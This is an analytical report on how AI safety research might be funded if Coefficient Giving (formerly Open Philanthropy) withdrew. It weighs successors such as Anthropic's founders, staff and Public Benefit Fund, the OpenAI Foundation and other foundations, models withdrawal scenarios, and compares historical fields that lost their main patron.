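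In Habryka's account of the crisis, which Pollock quotes in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Lightcone lost two of its three biggest funders. Besides Open Philanthropy, the other was presumably the FTX Future Fund; the Survival and Flourishing Fund remained. Habryka also believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. If so, Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support even though the people who assessed its grants thought well of its work.

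Small donors replaced part of the money fairly quickly. The first appeal had raised $1.62 million at one count, just over half of the $3 million Lightcone needed. A second appeal had raised $1.46 million of a $2 million goal by June 2026, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. Lightcone kept LessWrong running, and its conference campus in Berkeley hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in one year. Habryka now had to raise much of the budget from the public every year.

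In July 2026 Lightcone also opened a platform through which several donors can fund applicants together. *Lightcone Commons* lists about $5 million from Moskovitz among the tentative contributions to the first round. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered $10 million on condition that others matched it. Moskovitz was therefore prepared to let Lightcone help distribute his money two years after Good Ventures had excluded it, although this differed from funding LessWrong.

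Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a large replacement donor for part of its work within a few months. Good Ventures had supported much of its research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a late 2024 discussion, a Rethink Priorities employee reported that The Navigation Fund, another foundation, had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on digital minds but had no long-term commitment.

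In October 2025, about 16 months after the withdrawal, Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds. Good Ventures also agreed to consider more research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Forethought, a group that does such research, was still looking for money around then and thought it might find more good applicants than it could afford to hire. Coefficient Giving had endorsed the group and was recommending it to other donors.

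### What a larger cut would change

The 2024 withdrawal was too small to show that AI safety could survive without Good Ventures. If the foundation withdrew from at most a tenth of its AI work, the field lost no more than about $6 million a year, based on the 2024 estimate. Losing the 2025 funding of $400 million would be a loss more than 60 times as large. Lightcone could ask thousands of its website's readers for donations, but its first appeal raised about a hundredth of the amount of Resolution's grant.

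Conditions were also unusually favourable in 2024. Good Ventures was increasing its grants elsewhere, so other donors could concentrate on the areas it had left. Open Philanthropy's staff kept their jobs and invited donors interested in some of those areas to contact them. After a complete withdrawal, the same donors would have to choose between the abandoned projects and hundreds of others, perhaps without help from staff who knew the grantees. Good Ventures also could not replace some of the lost funding itself, as it did for digital minds. Some alternative sources of funding for small projects are now weaker too, because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and EA Funds is starting its replacement with only about $1 million.

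The 2024 decision led Open Philanthropy to speed up its work with other philanthropists, and the money it directed from them rose from over $100 million in 2024 to more than twice that in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). But Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding seems to have risen in the year after the withdrawal, because its own grants grew faster than everyone else's. This made the field more dependent on its main funder despite the public warning. A larger cut would cause more alarm and might attract new donors who had assumed that Good Ventures would always pay.

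## Who could replace Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving gave AI safety an estimated $400 million in 2025. Several possible successors have far more wealth than that, but most of it is in shares of AI companies, and many of the owners can't sell most of their shares until 2027. Few have promised a specific amount to AI safety.

A good successor would have money to spend soon, a commitment it could not easily drop, staff who can choose grants, and enough independence from the AI companies to fund research that might embarrass them. The table compares the main candidates on these points as of late November 2026.

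| Candidate | Money now | When it can give more | Binding? | Staff to choose grants | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Almost none of their shares | May to November 2027 | No | Outside advisers | Low |
| Anthropic's staff | About 10% of their shares | Early 2027 onwards | Only after they give | Outside advisers | Low |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $200 million, for studying AI and work | No date announced | At the company's discretion | None announced | None |
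| OpenAI Foundation | Mostly OpenAI shares | When it can sell shares | Public commitment of $25 billion, shared with health | Unclear | Low |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million a year for AI | At each grant round | No | Temporary evaluators | Moderate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Whatever its donors supply | When donors agree | No | Experienced advisers | Depends on the donor |
| General foundations | About $100 million a year for all AI issues | Already giving | Five-year pledge | Yes, mostly in other subjects | High |
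| Governments | Small research grants | By budget year | Until the next budget | Officials and academic reviewers | Fairly high |

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. They held about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, on 30 September 2026, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the 18 November offer price of $83 a share, 80 per cent of that holding would be worth $113 billion. An Associated Press story on KSL gives a similar figure of $112 billion. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $38 billion, based on investors' valuation of the company at the time.

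The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders can also give the money to any cause, and at least one plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by the Associated Press, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

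The founders also have to wait. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that they can transfer up to 29 per cent of their shares by mid-May 2027 at the latest, after the company's first-quarter results or 180 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever comes first. The restriction on the rest generally ends after the third-quarter results, and no later than November 2027. The first 29 per cent alone would be worth $41 billion at the offer price, about a hundred times what Coefficient Giving gave AI safety in 2025.

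Staff can sell some shares earlier. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, they could sell 10 per cent on the first day of trading in November and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. After that, they must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling. The first two sales cover less than half of their shares, which fits the Associated Press's report that many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring.

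Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares, giving three shares for every one donated by longer-serving employees and one for one for newer staff, so an early employee's gift of $1 million can become $4 million. In the prospectus, Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. The technology news site TechCrunch estimated that, at roughly $95 a share, these pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

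Grantees receive nothing from a pledge until the employee carries it out, and even then the money may go into a donor-advised fund. The donor can't take it back, but may wait years before recommending a grant. TechCrunch's interviews nevertheless suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. If staff directed 1 per cent of the estimated $76 billion to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million, nearly twice Coefficient Giving's 2025 level of support.

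### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. UA.News reports that this is nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at the offer price. The fund can add another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half, but Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that this is at the board's discretion. The first addition would require a share price of about $124.50.

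The fund is Anthropic's largest single pool of money set aside for public purposes, but probably the least suitable replacement for Coefficient Giving. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so Anthropic decides what it pays for. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Anthropic has also mentioned gifts to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people. But *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company. Anthropic has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions, so organisations that lobby for AI laws would need another donor.

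Anthropic estimates that about 20 per cent of its shares will serve public purposes. The fund, the staff pledges, the company's match and the founders' pledges total roughly 3 billion shares, or about 18 per cent. The estimate therefore almost certainly includes the pledges made by the founders, who are free to abandon them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 per cent of the company. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That seems low, since Anthropic listed at about three times as much, so the foundation's stake is probably worth more than Olson's estimate.

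The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that already owns its shares in OpenAI, so its money is safer than a founder's pledge. In October 2025 it also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", the second of which aims to reduce risks from AI. The sum covers both areas, so it does not show how much AI safety will receive. OpenAI was still a private company in November 2026, so the foundation could not sell a large stake as easily as if the shares were listed. The foundation is also not independent of OpenAI, since it appoints the company's board and its wealth depends on the company's success. It could fund basic alignment research without much difficulty, but an organisation that investigates OpenAI's failures would have good reason to refuse its money, even if it came without conditions.

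### Jaan Tallinn and Longview Philanthropy

Jaan Tallinn has supported AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund for years, so he is more likely than a new donor to keep funding the field. But the fund's annual giving would have to grow almost 15-fold to provide another $400 million a year. Like the newer candidates' wealth, Tallinn's is partly tied to Anthropic, because he led its first large investment round in 2021. If he still owns more than 0.5 per cent of the company, the lock-up may also restrict sales of his shares for up to a year.

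The fund's way of choosing grants would be easier to expand than its budget. It hires people who know the field to evaluate applications for a month or two, so it does not need a large permanent staff to give more. But temporary evaluators have less time to get to know grantees or help start new organisations.

Longview Philanthropy has the opposite problem, because its permanent staff know the field but it controls little money. It advises wealthy donors and makes grants with what they contribute, so even when it finds promising projects, it may have to wait for donors to decide. Transformer lists it among several advisers who could place money from Anthropic's staff, along with the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. But after MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security, Longview had far less to give in that field than it had planned, which is a reason for caution.

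### General foundations and governments

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, started a joint programme, Humanity AI, in October 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025), they committed $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, for democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. If they divided it equally among these five areas, security would receive $20 million a year, 5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. Some of that money would probably go to problems other than AI systems escaping human control.

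These foundations have the independence that the AI companies' donors lack. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, has said that decisions about AI are too important to leave to "a handful of companies". They employ experienced grantmakers and don't have to sell AI shares before paying a grant. They would be good successors for policy research and public-interest advocacy, but they have few obvious reasons to spend tens of millions of dollars on technical alignment research. They also change their priorities, as Ford did with area studies and MacArthur did with nuclear security.

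Governments could in principle replace all of Coefficient Giving's money. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, gives grants to outside researchers, though AI companies have helped pay for some of these grants. The US National Science Foundation has paid for AI safety research too. Such grants suit academic projects with a clear question and a fixed budget. They are less useful to a young nonprofit that needs money for rent, managers and work it has not yet planned.

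Public money also arrives slowly, because a government usually has to approve a budget, open a competition and have experts judge the applications. A foundation can sometimes decide in weeks. Governments can withdraw money they have already awarded, as happened with Title VI grants in 2025. The UK institute could also hire researchers itself, although it could not employ people whose job is to criticise government policy.

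### When AI companies' shareholders pay their critics

Anthropic's policy on managing dangerous models, which it revised in February 2026, recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and formerly ran Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An organisation such as METR could follow the rule by owning no shares in Anthropic but still depend on donations from employees with large shareholdings.

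The conflict can arise without a donor threatening a grantee. At the offer price, a 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by $1.1 billion. A donor who cares about malaria could sincerely conclude that a report damaging to the company would do more harm than good, because it would leave less money for mosquito nets. Grantees might also soften their criticism without being asked.

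Shareholders who work at the company also have influence over it. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees who have pledged the most may therefore have the most say in the company's decisions. The Public Benefit Fund's own shares carry no votes.

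The conflict may be manageable for two reasons. Donors who have sold all their shares no longer gain when the price rises, and many Anthropic employees joined because they worried about AI. The company tries to select for this concern, and Fortune (2026) reports that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI work for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy. The question shows that managers have noticed the problem, but candidates know which answer the interviewer hopes for, so their answers are poor evidence of what staff would do with real money at stake.

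Some organisations will probably receive very little of this money. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. If she is right about the refusal, a withdrawal would not hurt PauseAI US directly. The groups with most to lose are those that Coefficient Giving supports but AI employees would rather not fund, such as some advocates of strict regulation.

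### Too few grantmakers or too little money

Coefficient Giving's AI teams argue that a shortage of people who can choose grants now limits the field more than a shortage of money does. In the spring of 2026, they expected a new grantmaker to place more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. They often hired fewer people than planned, and the money those people would have given away usually went unspent for another year. They were recruiting when they made this argument, so they had an interest in stressing how much each hire mattered. But Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also blamed hiring difficulties for its slow spending in 2024, which was embarrassing for him to admit.

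Others who place large donations have had similar trouble. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A grantmaker has to judge whether a research plan makes sense, whether its leaders can manage more people, and whether the work might do harm. If nobody is working on an important problem, the grantmaker may need to persuade somebody to start an organisation.

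One critic replied that several well-known groups, including METR and the training programme MATS, could each make good use of another $10 million, and that funding them would take little research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already makes grants of this kind with evaluators who work for a couple of months. If its grants are good, Coefficient Giving could do the same and spend its money sooner.

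Coefficient Giving's staff answered that a group can have room for more money without being the best use of it. Some grantees also keep part of their budget open because they want other donors, and others are waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do. The staff added that they were spending more time creating organisations, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

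Both sides are probably right about different grants. The shortage of grantmakers slows the creation of new organisations, while known organisations could absorb more money with modest checking. After a withdrawal, renewing grants to existing organisations would be the most urgent task, so a lack of staff would do less damage than the recruiting argument implies. Successors would still need to know which grantees were doing well, and much of that knowledge is in the heads of Coefficient Giving's staff.

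The argument also assumes that donors have already decided to give. After MacArthur left nuclear security, a lack of money clearly limited the field, because the remaining funders could pay for only a small part of the promising proposals they received. The same could happen in AI safety if its new donors lost their wealth or their interest in the field.

### The shares behind the promises

Anthropic's first week of trading showed how quickly the value of a pledge can change. The shares reached $115.10 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at $2 trillion, according to Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*. Mint's *Nvidia vs Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that they closed that day at $97.17 and the next at $88.91. On 25 November they fell as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).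 This was 11 per cent below the offer price and 36 per cent below the peak six days earlier.

The next table shows what the shares in each commitment would be worth at those prices. The last row shows their value if the price fell much further, to $25. The table includes the whole of each commitment, although only part would go to AI safety.

| Anthropic share price | Founders' pledges ($ billions) | Staff pledges and match ($ billions) | Public Benefit Fund ($ billions) |
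|---|---|---|---|
| $115.10 (peak) | 157 | 92 | 98 |
| $83 (offer price) | 113 | 66 | 71 |
| $73.85 (25 November low) | 101 | 59 | 63 |
| $25 (assumed) | 34 | 20 | 21 |

The same fall reduced other donors' wealth. Investors worried about the debt behind the new data centres and whether AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending. By 25 November an index of chip makers had fallen more than 43 per cent since June. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, dropped 14 per cent in a day because investors feared OpenAI would struggle to raise money. Weinberg also reports that OpenAI may find it harder to list its shares, which would delay any sale of shares by the OpenAI Foundation.

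Having ten donors makes a field safer than having one only if the donors are unlikely to run short of money at the same time. The wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff, the OpenAI Foundation and, to some extent, Tallinn depends on the value of AI companies. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which also spends heavily on AI. A crash could therefore lead Good Ventures to cut its grants and leave its possible successors with less to give. Soviet studies was in a similar position after the Cold War, when many of its funders lost their reason to support it at the same time.

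General foundations usually spread their endowments across many industries, so they are less exposed to a fall in AI shares. On 20 November, most shares outside technology rose while those of AI companies fell, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 3.7 per cent that day because technology makes up so much of it. A foundation that holds the whole market therefore owns a good deal of AI.

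AI's new donors would still have plenty to give if share prices fell. At $25 a share, the founders' pledges would be worth 85 times what Coefficient Giving gave AI safety in 2025. The greater danger is that donors would wait for prices to recover before giving. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, even though Good Ventures could have funded many more years of grants. Employees worried about their jobs would have even more reason to keep their money.

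A crash might also weaken the case for funding the field. If AI companies cut their research, some donors would conclude that dangerous systems were further away. Others might see a chance to fund safety work before development sped up again. The companies would probably shrink their safety teams too, and their former employees would apply to nonprofits that had less money to hire them.

### Three possible withdrawals

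The following cases use 2025 as a baseline, when Coefficient Giving provided about $400 million and other private grantmakers about $155 million. They assume that Coefficient Giving keeps its existing promises to grantees. The amounts for other donors are guesses, meant mainly to show which assumptions matter. The cases leave out the OpenAI Foundation, whose grants could fill part of the gap. If Coefficient Giving's AI grants have since approached $1 billion a year, the gap left by a complete withdrawal would be up to two and a half times as large.

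| $ millions | Half cut over three years | Full stop in six months | Full stop in an AI crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in the first year | 67 | 400 | 400 |
| Change in existing funders' giving | +31 | +78 | −47 |
| New giving by AI companies' founders and staff | +50 | +120 | +40 |
| New giving by general foundations and governments | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Net replacement | 81 | 208 | 3 |
| Share replaced | All | 52% | Under 1% |

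In the half cut, Coefficient Giving announces in January 2027 that its AI giving will fall to $200 million in three equal yearly steps. Existing funders raise their giving by 20 per cent, a modest rise given that the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than doubled its AI giving in 2025. Anthropic's staff and other AI employees give $50 million in the first year, less than 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic's staff had pledged at the November low. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are still there to advise them.

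The field would lose no money overall in that first year, but some grantees would. Employees of AI companies would probably favour technical research and training, since they understand the work and may know the researchers. It would be harder to fund lobbying for strict AI laws, or outside tests of the companies' models by testers who refused money from shareholders. General foundations could support both, but this case assumes they give nothing extra in the first year. By the third year the yearly gap would be $200 million. The founders could sell their shares by then, so the result would depend on whether they kept their pledges.

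In the full-stop scenario, Coefficient Giving announces in January 2027 that it will make no new AI grants after June, and the table covers the following 12 months. Existing funders increase their giving by half. New donors from the AI companies hire four of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, who each grant $30 million. Under these assumptions, the field replaces about half of the lost funding.

How much of the loss the field would replace depends most on how many grantmakers move. If none moved, the new donors would give nothing and the field would replace 22 per cent of the loss. If ten moved, it would replace 97 per cent. The real range is probably narrower, because donors can renew grants to well-known organisations without much help.

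Even if replacement funding eventually reached a good total, the field could suffer serious damage in the first few months. The founders could sell only part of their shares before November 2027, and new teams would still be learning the field. Organisations whose grants ended in the summer might close before anyone reviewed them. Individuals would also find it harder to get small grants, because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and large donors rarely have time for them. Very large projects would be at risk too, because few donors would want to promise as much to one new organisation as Coefficient Giving did to Resolution. The surviving field would probably consist more of established research groups and less of newcomers, independent researchers and critics of the companies.

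The third case has the same six months' notice, but Anthropic's shares fall to $25 and stay there for a year, with similar falls at other AI companies. Existing funders cut their grants by 30 per cent. AI employees and founders give $40 million, a third of what they give without a crash, and general foundations and governments add $10 million. The new money barely covers the cuts by existing funders. The field's outside funding falls from $555 million to about $158 million, a drop of more than 70 per cent.

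Almost every kind of work would lose money in this case, though university professors and government scientists would keep their salaries and a few nonprofits could live on their reserves. Training programmes would have trouble placing their graduates, because nonprofits and companies would both be cutting jobs. Organisations that test companies' models might have to take the companies' money or close, at a time when the companies had less to spend.

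Still, this result depends much more on how much the donors choose to give than on how much they can afford. If Anthropic's founders gave AI safety 1 per cent of their reduced pledges, the field would receive $340 million and could replace most of what it had lost. The founders could transfer enough shares to give this much from May 2027, a few weeks before Coefficient Giving would make its last grants in this scenario.

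## What separates the fields that survived from those that shrank

Most of these fields still existed ten years after their main funder left, but some were much smaller. The table compares twelve withdrawals. The "posts" column covers only positions that a university would keep paying for after the grants ended. The entries in that column and the demand column are judgements, since few of the histories give figures for either. The table leaves out Good Ventures' partial withdrawal of 2024, which was small and recent.

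| Field and departing funder | Kind of withdrawal | Warning | Share of money lost | University posts | Successor funder | Outside demand | Later condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General social science (Rockefeller, 1935) | Change of priorities | Five or six years | Unknown | Many | Ford, after the war | Strong for economics | About 1940: main grantees all open |
| Anthropology (Rockefeller, 1933) | Change of priorities | Four or five years in Sydney | Unknown | Many | Viking Fund, from 1941 | Weak until the war | 1940s: departments open, new money arriving |
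| Child study (Rockefeller, 1929 to about 1940) | Merger, then slow decline | About twelve years | Unknown | Many in research | Federal agencies, twenty years later | Weak for research | About 1950: most institutes open, parent education faded |
| Public administration (Spelman Fund, 1949) | Closure | Unknown | Unknown | Many | Universities and governments | Strong | Early 1960s: schools still open |
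| Cybernetics meetings (Macy, 1953) | End of an experiment | Some, length unknown | All the meetings' money | None | US armed forces, from 1958, for one laboratory | Weak | 1963: laboratory active, no national society |
| Cybernetics laboratory (US armed forces, about 1970) | Change in the law | Up to three years | Most | Few | None | Weak | 1976: closed |
| Area studies (Ford, from 1966) | Change of priorities | Gradual retreat | Perhaps half of outside money for centres | Many | Title VI, already running | Strong but uneven | 1976: smaller, most centres open |
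| Soviet studies (US government, 1993–96) | Loss of purpose | About two years | Four-fifths of federal research grants | Many | None | Fell sharply | 2001: association membership down by nearly a quarter |
| Nuclear security (MacArthur, 2021–23) | Change of priorities | Nearly three years | About 32% | Few | Partial | Weak among those able to pay | 2026: perhaps a quarter less private money after inflation |
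| Biomedical engineering (Whitaker, 2006) | Planned closure | At least six years | Probably under 6% of research money | Many | National Institutes of Health | Strong | 2020s: over 100 university programmes |
| Law and economics (Olin, 2005) | Planned closure | About twenty years, exact date open | Unknown | Many | None found | Strong from law students | Unclear |
| AI safety (FTX, 2022) | Collapse | None | A quarter to a third | Few | Open Philanthropy and others | Rising fast | 2025: almost three times as many staff |

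### Permanent posts

Child study is the best evidence that permanent posts matter, because the same patron paid for research institutes and mothers' groups at the same time, both as part of Lawrence Frank's plan. Universities kept most of the institutes, while the mothers' groups faded.

Soviet studies is the main case against the explanation that tenured specialists kept fields alive. It had plenty of them in 1991 and shrank anyway, because tenure protects a specialist's job without obliging the department to hire a replacement when the specialist leaves.

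Research on interrupted grants supports the narrower claim that posts protect the people who have them. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied American laboratories whose grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lapsed for more than 30 days. They linked university payment records to tax records and compared the change among people in interrupted laboratories with the change among similar people elsewhere over the same period (a "difference-in-differences" design). In laboratories with a single major grant, an interruption raised the probability that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 per cent. About half of the people pushed out seem to have left permanently.

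Trainees suffered most in the study by Tham and colleagues, which found no effect on where faculty members worked or on laboratories with several grants. Similar people were vulnerable in the historical cases, including young anthropologists who had not yet done their fieldwork and recent recruits to nuclear security.

Universities can protect junior staff for a while. Audhya, who works at a university medical school, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his university was paying some laboratories' costs during the current disruption to federal funding but could not do so indefinitely. He also said that the success rate of grant applications from early-stage researchers had fallen from about 26 per cent in fiscal 2024 to about 19 per cent in fiscal 2025. A field can lose new researchers this way even if all its professors keep their jobs.

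### A successor funder

Area studies best fits the explanation that a field survives when another funder takes over. Title VI was already paying for university centres when Ford began to leave, and the field's dependence on Title VI became clear when the Nixon administration cut the programme's budget. The child-study institutes count against this explanation, because most of them stayed open for about twenty years before substantial federal money arrived.

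A funder already in place helps more than one that arrives later. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) measured spending in NIH laboratories from three months before a delayed renewal to a year after it. Interrupted laboratories cut their spending by half over the period, and by more than 90 per cent in the worst month. Those with other grants cut less.

The strongest evidence for the value of replacement money comes from the former Soviet Union. After the Russian economy collapsed in the 1990s, many leading scientists took jobs abroad and thousands of others left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002). George Soros financed emergency grants for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists, with eligibility set by a formula. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should otherwise have been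 much alike.

The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and led more of them to stay in science, and these effects lasted. Ganguli contrasts this with earlier research, which found that grants made little difference to scientists' work. She attributes the large effect to how little money Soviet scientists had, so similar grants would probably achieve less in a field whose members could find other funding.

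A new funder may also pay for different work. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who had worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They compared researchers in narrow fields where federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40 per cent with researchers in fields that had no such cuts.

| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
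|---|---|
| Total research funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that receive any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company | Down by about 80% of the average |

Private money replaced part of the funding researchers had lost, but they published less and patented more. The papers that went unwritten tended to be basic research that other scientists would have cited often, while the extra patents were of lower quality and more often belonged to companies. Babina and colleagues think contracts are the most likely reason. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or sell their results, whereas companies ask for rights over the research they fund.

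Foundations also have their own aims, though they would not normally demand patents. After MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security, the new consortium paid for specific projects rather than organisations' general costs.

### Time to prepare

The Whitaker Foundation's closure is the best evidence that long notice helps, because universities used the time to put professors on their own payrolls. But AI safety had no notice before FTX collapsed, and its workforce still almost tripled in three years. Nuclear security had nearly three years' warning and a generous final round of grants, and even so, most of its main organisations doubted that they could carry on as before.

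A grant with several years left to run can give researchers time to prepare for a funder's withdrawal. Babina and colleagues found that researchers without recent awards accounted for all the effects of the federal cuts. Those who had just won a grant could apparently wait until money returned to their field. But those cuts were temporary, and when a main funder leaves for good, the money may not return.

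The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds each of its university-based Engineering Research Centers for ten or eleven years and then expects the centre to support itself. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, sent questionnaires to the directors of all 33 centres that had reached this point, and well over 70 per cent replied. Of the 33 centres, 27 (82 per cent) were still working in much the same way.

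The centres that survived usually shrank. More than 80 per cent reported less money than before, and 62 per cent had fewer faculty members taking part. Their average annual funding was about $6 million, but the median was only about $2 million, because a few centres had grown enormously. NSF had supplied roughly a third to a half of a typical centre's budget, and directors had used its money for things other funders avoided, such as basic research, shared facilities and undergraduates.

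All the centres that later disbanded came from the first four annual groups. Most of the early centres had spent the transition applying for another large NSF grant. Only three won a second award of the same kind, and one of those completed the full term. NSF later required centres seeking renewal for their sixth year to have a plan for self-sufficiency, and it reduced its payments during the last two years. These changes may have helped, but the early centres also had more time to fail by 2010. Even with a decade's notice, three-quarters of the centres thought NSF had been too optimistic about their ability to support themselves.

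Denmark's first 44 centres of excellence, which opened between 1993 and 2002, also had fixed-term grants of about five years, which could be extended by five more after an evaluation. For *Centers of Excellence from the Danish National Research Foundation 1993-2005*, Alnor, Schneider and Degn (2023) surveyed the centres' directors and interviewed researchers and university leaders. They list the period after the grant among the main difficulties.

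Charities that depend on one donor may have even fewer options. The board of The Atlantic Philanthropies decided in 2002 to make its final grants by 2016. As the money for Ireland ran out, Older and Bolder, which had campaigned successfully for a national strategy on ageing, prepared to close. Another group, Marriage Equality, went from three full-time employees to one, according to The Irish Times. Its director may have known for years that the grant would end, but could do little about it without another donor.

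### Continued demand

Soviet studies fits this explanation best, because students stopped studying Russian while federal research grants were still rising. Anthropology is harder to explain this way, because its departments survived the 1930s with little outside demand.

Demand also has to come from somebody who will pay. After 2022, the growing risk of nuclear war made arms control more necessary, but governments were no keener to finance outside critics. The engineering centres had a milder form of this problem. Their directors told Williams and Lewis that companies valued long-term research but were generally unwilling to support it, and most of the centres took on more short, applied projects as they came to rely on industry. A centre's courses were a safer source of support. Williams and Lewis concluded that a centre was more likely to last if its university valued its teaching enough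 to keep it going.

Demand and university posts together explain the outcomes better than either does alone. The Macy meetings were too small a part of cybernetics to judge, and the later condition of law and economics is unclear, which leaves ten withdrawals. Five of these fields had strong or rising demand: social science, public administration, area studies, biomedical engineering and AI safety. All five survived, if we count area studies, which recovered after the 1970s. Among the five with weak demand, anthropology and child study had posts and survived. Nuclear security and the cybernetics laboratory had few posts; the first shrank and the second closed. Only Soviet studies shrank despite having many posts.

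Demand for a field's work probably has the most influence on whether the field grows, while posts help it survive periods of low demand. A successor funder and a long warning seem to matter less on their own. A long warning is most useful to grantees who have other options, and a successor is easier to find when other people already want the work.

### Evaluations of foundation exits

Foundations have seldom studied the effects of their exits. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, called the literature "painfully thin" and interviewed 19 people about more than a dozen exits. In one case, the board had committed to five years, but the staff believed they had ten. The board declined to renew the programme after five years, and only two of its ten grantees could continue the work as planned.

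Kibbe concluded that an exit was hardest when the funder had placed itself at the centre of the work, when it gave far more than anyone else, and when its support ended sooner than grantees expected. Patron-built fields meet the first two conditions almost by definition. One foundation told her that its central role had made other donors harder to attract, because they thought the subject was already taken care of. If that is common, a main funder can make a successor less likely long before it decides to leave.

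She also found that last-minute help with fundraising tended to disappoint. One foundation, which had created most of the organisations it was leaving, hired fundraising consultants for them and could not name a single success. Another foundation did better when it brought new donors to the work itself.

Behrens and Gordillo's survey gives another reason to distrust foundations' accounts of how carefully they left. Among foundations with a formal exit plan, 90 per cent said grantees had contributed to it, but none of the nonprofits surveyed said a departing foundation had included them in its planning. Nonprofits also complained that a final grant for general costs was especially difficult to replace, although Kibbe's interviewees were happiest with final grants that were large and flexible. The two findings are compatible, since nonprofits that find flexible money useful will also miss it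 when it ends.

The S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation sponsored both evaluations. Kibbe worked for the foundation, which also commissioned the survey. Neither evaluation compares grantees that lost a funder with similar organisations that kept theirs, so neither can show how much of the later trouble the exit caused.

### Limits of the comparison

Twelve withdrawals are too few to separate four explanations. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, more than the number of cases. The cases are also not independent, since four involve Rockefeller money (three of them in the same decade) and two concern cybernetics.

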